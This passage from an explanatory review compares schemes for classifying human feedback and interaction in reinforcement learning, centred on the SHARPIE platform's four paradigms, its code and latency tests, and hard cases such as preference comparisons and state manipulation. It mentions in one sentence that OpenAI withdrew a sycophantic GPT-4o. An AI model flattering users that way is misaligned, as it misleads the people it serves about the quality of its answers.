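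A failed evaluation can send the project back to either of the earlier phases. Retzlaff and colleagues asked what kind of explanation people need in each phase. Their running example is a robot that finds its way through a forest. The specialist who builds it may want an exhaustive account of how the model works, while the person operating it in the forest needs a short explanation that does not distract them.

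The four SHARPIE paradigms mostly describe what happens during learning and deployment. They don't cover someone who tests the forest robot and rejects it, because that person has not sent it a message, overridden it, worked beside it or rewarded it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o was a decision of this kind, because it replaced one whole policy with another.

### By the properties of the feedback

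In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and described feedback by nine properties instead of sorting it into a few types. Together, the properties had to cover every paper surveyed and distinguish significantly different approaches, and each one had to matter to communication between people and agents.

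Three of the properties are enough to distinguish four common kinds of feedback: the person's intent, whether the feedback concerns one piece of behaviour or compares several, and whether it concerns something the agent did or something it might have done.

| Feedback | Intent | Relation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Evaluate | Absolute | Observed |
| Comparison of two clips | Evaluate | Relative | Observed |
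| Demonstration | Instruct | Absolute | Hypothetical |
| Correction | Instruct | Relative | Observed |

The other properties include whether the person gives the feedback deliberately, whether it concerns a single step or the agent's behaviour as a whole, and whether the person volunteers it or answers a request. The first seven properties alone allow 768 combinations, though not all of them make sense.

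A program should interpret volunteered feedback differently from feedback it requests, because people who volunteer feedback choose which behaviour to judge, instead of the program choosing for them. Metz and colleagues note that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to mean that an answer was very good or very bad. Treating these ratings as a representative sample will therefore distort estimates of what users think of ordinary answers.

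This is the most detailed of the five schemes, but it covers only feedback that a program can use to learn a reward. A human teammate fits the scheme only by giving such feedback unintentionally, for example when a householder cleans up after a robot without meaning to teach it and the robot learns from that.

### From eight use cases to four paradigms

The January 2025 version of *SHARPIE* gave eight illustrative use cases rather than a classification. The developers said that the list was not comprehensive and that only some of the use cases would be implemented at first. They have not stated how the eight relate to the four later paradigms. The table gives the nearest match for each.

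| Use case | What the person does | Nearest paradigm | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward annotation | Rewards an agent as it moves through a maze | Human rewards | Good |
| Exploration | Designs mazes and picks promising policies | None | Poor |
| Teaching | Demonstrates how to cover a set of landmarks | Overrides | Good, if demonstrations count as overrides |
| Action delegation | Shares control of a car with the agent | Overrides | Good |
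| Task specification | Describes tasks in Minecraft | Messages | Good, unless a program turns the description into rewards |
| Human-AI teaming | Plays a game of predators and prey alongside agents | Human agents, with messages | Good |
| Utility elicitation | Chooses among finished policies | Human rewards | Poor |
| Shared decision support | Agrees with others on how to run a dam | Messages | Poor |

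In all three of the poor fits, the person selects a whole policy. In the utility elicitation case, an agent learns several ways to trade the treasure it collects against the time it spends under water, and the person picks one. Suppose the choices are treasure worth 5 in 3 minutes, 20 in 8 minutes or 50 in 20 minutes, and a minute is worth $w$ to the person. Someone who picks the middle policy over the short one has $20 - 8w > 5 - 3w$, so $w$ is below 3. Picking it over the long one means $20 - 8w > 50 - 20w$, so $w$ is above 2.5. Human rewards is the nearest paradigm because the choice gives information about the person's reward function. The fit is still poor because the agent has already finished learning, and the choice changes none of the rewards it receives.

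The dam is even harder to classify. An upstream village, a downstream village and the dam's operators want different things from the water. The program works out policies that balance their interests and shows them examples, and the three groups have to reach an agreement. The program's advice is a message, but much of the interaction is between the people.

*Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making*, a short conference paper by Aydin, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025), mentions channels for coordination, teaching and overriding, but no paradigms. The four paradigms appear in the anonymous 2026 manuscript of *SHARPIE*. No published version has turned up, and one might word them differently. The public preprint was last revised on 3 February 2025, and in May 2026 co-author Frans Oliehoek's web page still listed *SHARPIE* as an unrefereed preprint.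 The front page of SHARPIE's documentation lists research topics such as action delegation and human-AI teaming, but does not mention the four paradigms.

### Lines of code and frames per second

The 2026 manuscript tests whether the platform can handle all four paradigms by connecting one well-known study of each kind to it. It counts the lines of code needed to pass information between the participant, the agent and the environment, excluding comments and blank lines. The count also excludes the code that trains the agent or runs the environment, because the platform does not supply it.

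| Study | Paradigm | Lines of code | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Messages | 17 | 5 |
| DAgger | Overrides | 65 | 5 |
| Overcooked | Human agents | 29 | 6 |
| TAMER | Human rewards | 31 | 5 |

The text also mentions a 43-line implementation of DAgger without explaining the difference. Much of that code moved the Super Mario Bros. environment off an old version of Gym, OpenAI's library of reinforcement learning environments, and translated the participant's key presses. The higher count is therefore weak evidence that overrides are harder to support than messages.

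The authors call these replications, but they reproduced only the connections and report no agent scores or participant results. The original Overcooked agents depend on outdated code, but the authors say someone with working versions could repeat the full user study.

They also measured speed, with a target of 30 frames per second. Up to 250 simulated participants acted at once in an environment that ignored their actions and sent back small images of random noise. In a separate test, one simulated participant connected over increasingly slow networks. The delay in the table is the median time between sending an action and receiving the resulting image.

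| Condition | Frames per second | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 participant | 32.5 | 20 |
| 50 participants | 29.7 | 20 |
| 100 participants | 23.0 | 28 |
| 250 participants | 10.6 | 69 |
| Network delay within a country | 26.8 | 27 |
| Network delay within a continent | 14.6 | 58 |
| Worldwide network delay | 4.6 | 209 |

The manuscript reports that performance holds up to 100 participants, but its own figures show a 29% drop in frame rate at that point. Its summary describes interaction between distant participants as "seamless", with delays within 0.21 seconds. That delay matches the worldwide test, but fewer than five frames per second would probably be too slow for a task in which two cooks have to avoid each other. The manuscript later recommends such distances only for experiments that depend less on real-time interaction.

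Adding up to 250 agents did not slow the platform down, but these agents chose their actions at random, and large neural networks would need far more computing power. Larger images reduced the frame rate even with one participant, to 12 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels.

How much a delay matters depends on the paradigm. A delay of 0.2 seconds makes no difference to someone typing an instruction for SayCan. In TAMER, however, the program commonly attributes a trainer's button press to what the agent did 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. If sending the image to the trainer and the press back adds about 0.2 seconds, the program has to look that much further back, or it will attribute the press to the wrong actions.

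These tests show that the software can carry four kinds of signal, but not that the four categories are complete, because each study was chosen to represent an existing category. To test completeness, researchers could take studies chosen for other reasons and look for one that fits no category, much as Metz and colleagues required every paper in their survey to fit their classification. They could also check whether the categories are separate by looking for a single signal that fits two of them.

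### Five hard cases

The manuscript groups learning from demonstrations with overrides, but when a person records a demonstration before training starts, there is no agent whose action they could override. The recording is data, and its effect depends on the program that later uses it. That program can train a policy directly on the recording or use it to train a reward model, as in the study of six kinds of feedback that Metz led in 2025.

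Even DAgger, the manuscript's example of an override, doesn't fit that category well. In its simplest version, the learner controls every step after the first round, and the person only labels each step with the action they would have taken. The label affects the next policy but not the action the learner takes. Najar and Chetouani's term, "corrective instruction", describes this better.

When the person in Abel and colleagues' lava grid blocks a move, the agent also receives a penalty, so one decision changes both the action and the reward. Abel and colleagues call this action pruning, though under their own scheme it belongs to the combination of action and reward. SHARPIE can accommodate this case easily because it says the paradigms often occur together. Distinguishing action from reward is helpful here because it suggests testing the block and the penalty separately. When Saunders and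 colleagues gave agents the penalty without the block, the agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes.

When a person compares two clips and clicks the better one, the agent never receives the click, although it looks like a message. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the click trains a reward model, so it counts as a human reward. In direct preference optimisation, the same click changes the policy without a reward model. Which paradigm the click belongs to therefore depends on software that the person may know nothing about. Schemes that classify what the person does avoid this problem. Koppol and colleagues class the click as Sorting, and Metz and colleagues class it as a relative evaluation, however the software uses it.

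**A person who redesigns the maze.** Suppose a manager moves some shelves between runs so that the warehouse cart can deliver through the left aisle on its second step instead of its fourth. Turning left is now worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, more than the 8.10 for turning right. The manager has changed the transition function $T$ itself, whereas the presence of the worker in the aisle was one of the inputs to an unchanged $T$. This redesign fits none of the four ways, though a manager who moved shelves while the cart was driving could be called a human agent.

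The manuscript is inconsistent about its third paradigm. The text defines it as people acting as agents, but the table of studies calls it "environment" and the summary says the case studies illustrate "environment modification". In the study that represents this paradigm, the participant cooks soup and does not change the kitchen. Environment redesign is also too important to omit by accident, since Jha and colleagues' agents learned to work with people largely because the kitchens kept changing.

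In Abel and colleagues' state manipulation, a person alters what the agent sees, for example by hiding confusing features or pointing out useful ones. In the notation for the four paradigms, a message adds something to the policy's input, giving $\pi(a \mid s, m)$, whereas state manipulation replaces the input with an edited version, giving $\pi(a \mid \phi(s))$. The agent receives only the edited version, so it can't ignore the change as it could ignore a message.

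Suppose a worker is in the right aisle half the time. A cart that can see the worker turns left when the aisle is occupied and right when it is free, which is worth $0.5 \times 7.29 + 0.5 \times 8.10 \approx 7.70$ on average. If someone covers the camera, the cart has to make the same choice every time, and its best choice is to turn right, for an average of 7.33. That person has lowered the cart's average without overriding it or changing its reward. The manuscript's diagram shows observations passing between the environment and the agents, but none of the four paradigms covers a change to them.

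### Connections and meanings

The best defence of the division is that it sorts the connections in a system, regardless of what people mean by using them. Someone setting up an experiment has to decide whether participants need a text box, a set of controls, a character of their own or a reward button, and where the program should send their input. They can make those decisions using the four paradigms, but not using schemes based on intent or mental effort.

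On this reading, several of the hard cases are weaker objections. A recorded demonstration needs no live connection to the agent, so a platform for live experiments can treat it as a file. Blocking an action and giving a penalty uses two connections. A comparison is classified by where the program sends it, even if another program would send it somewhere else.

Researchers who leave meanings aside can miss cases where people use a channel for something other than its intended purpose. The people who taught Sophie to bake a cake used the reward channel to give instructions, a mismatch that is visible only when one compares the connection with the intent.

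The defence does not cover redesigning the maze or altering the view. A person who moves a wall or covers a camera is also connected to the system, and a platform would need an interface for each action. The developers had planned an interface for the first in 2025, in a use case on exploration that let participants design the mazes.
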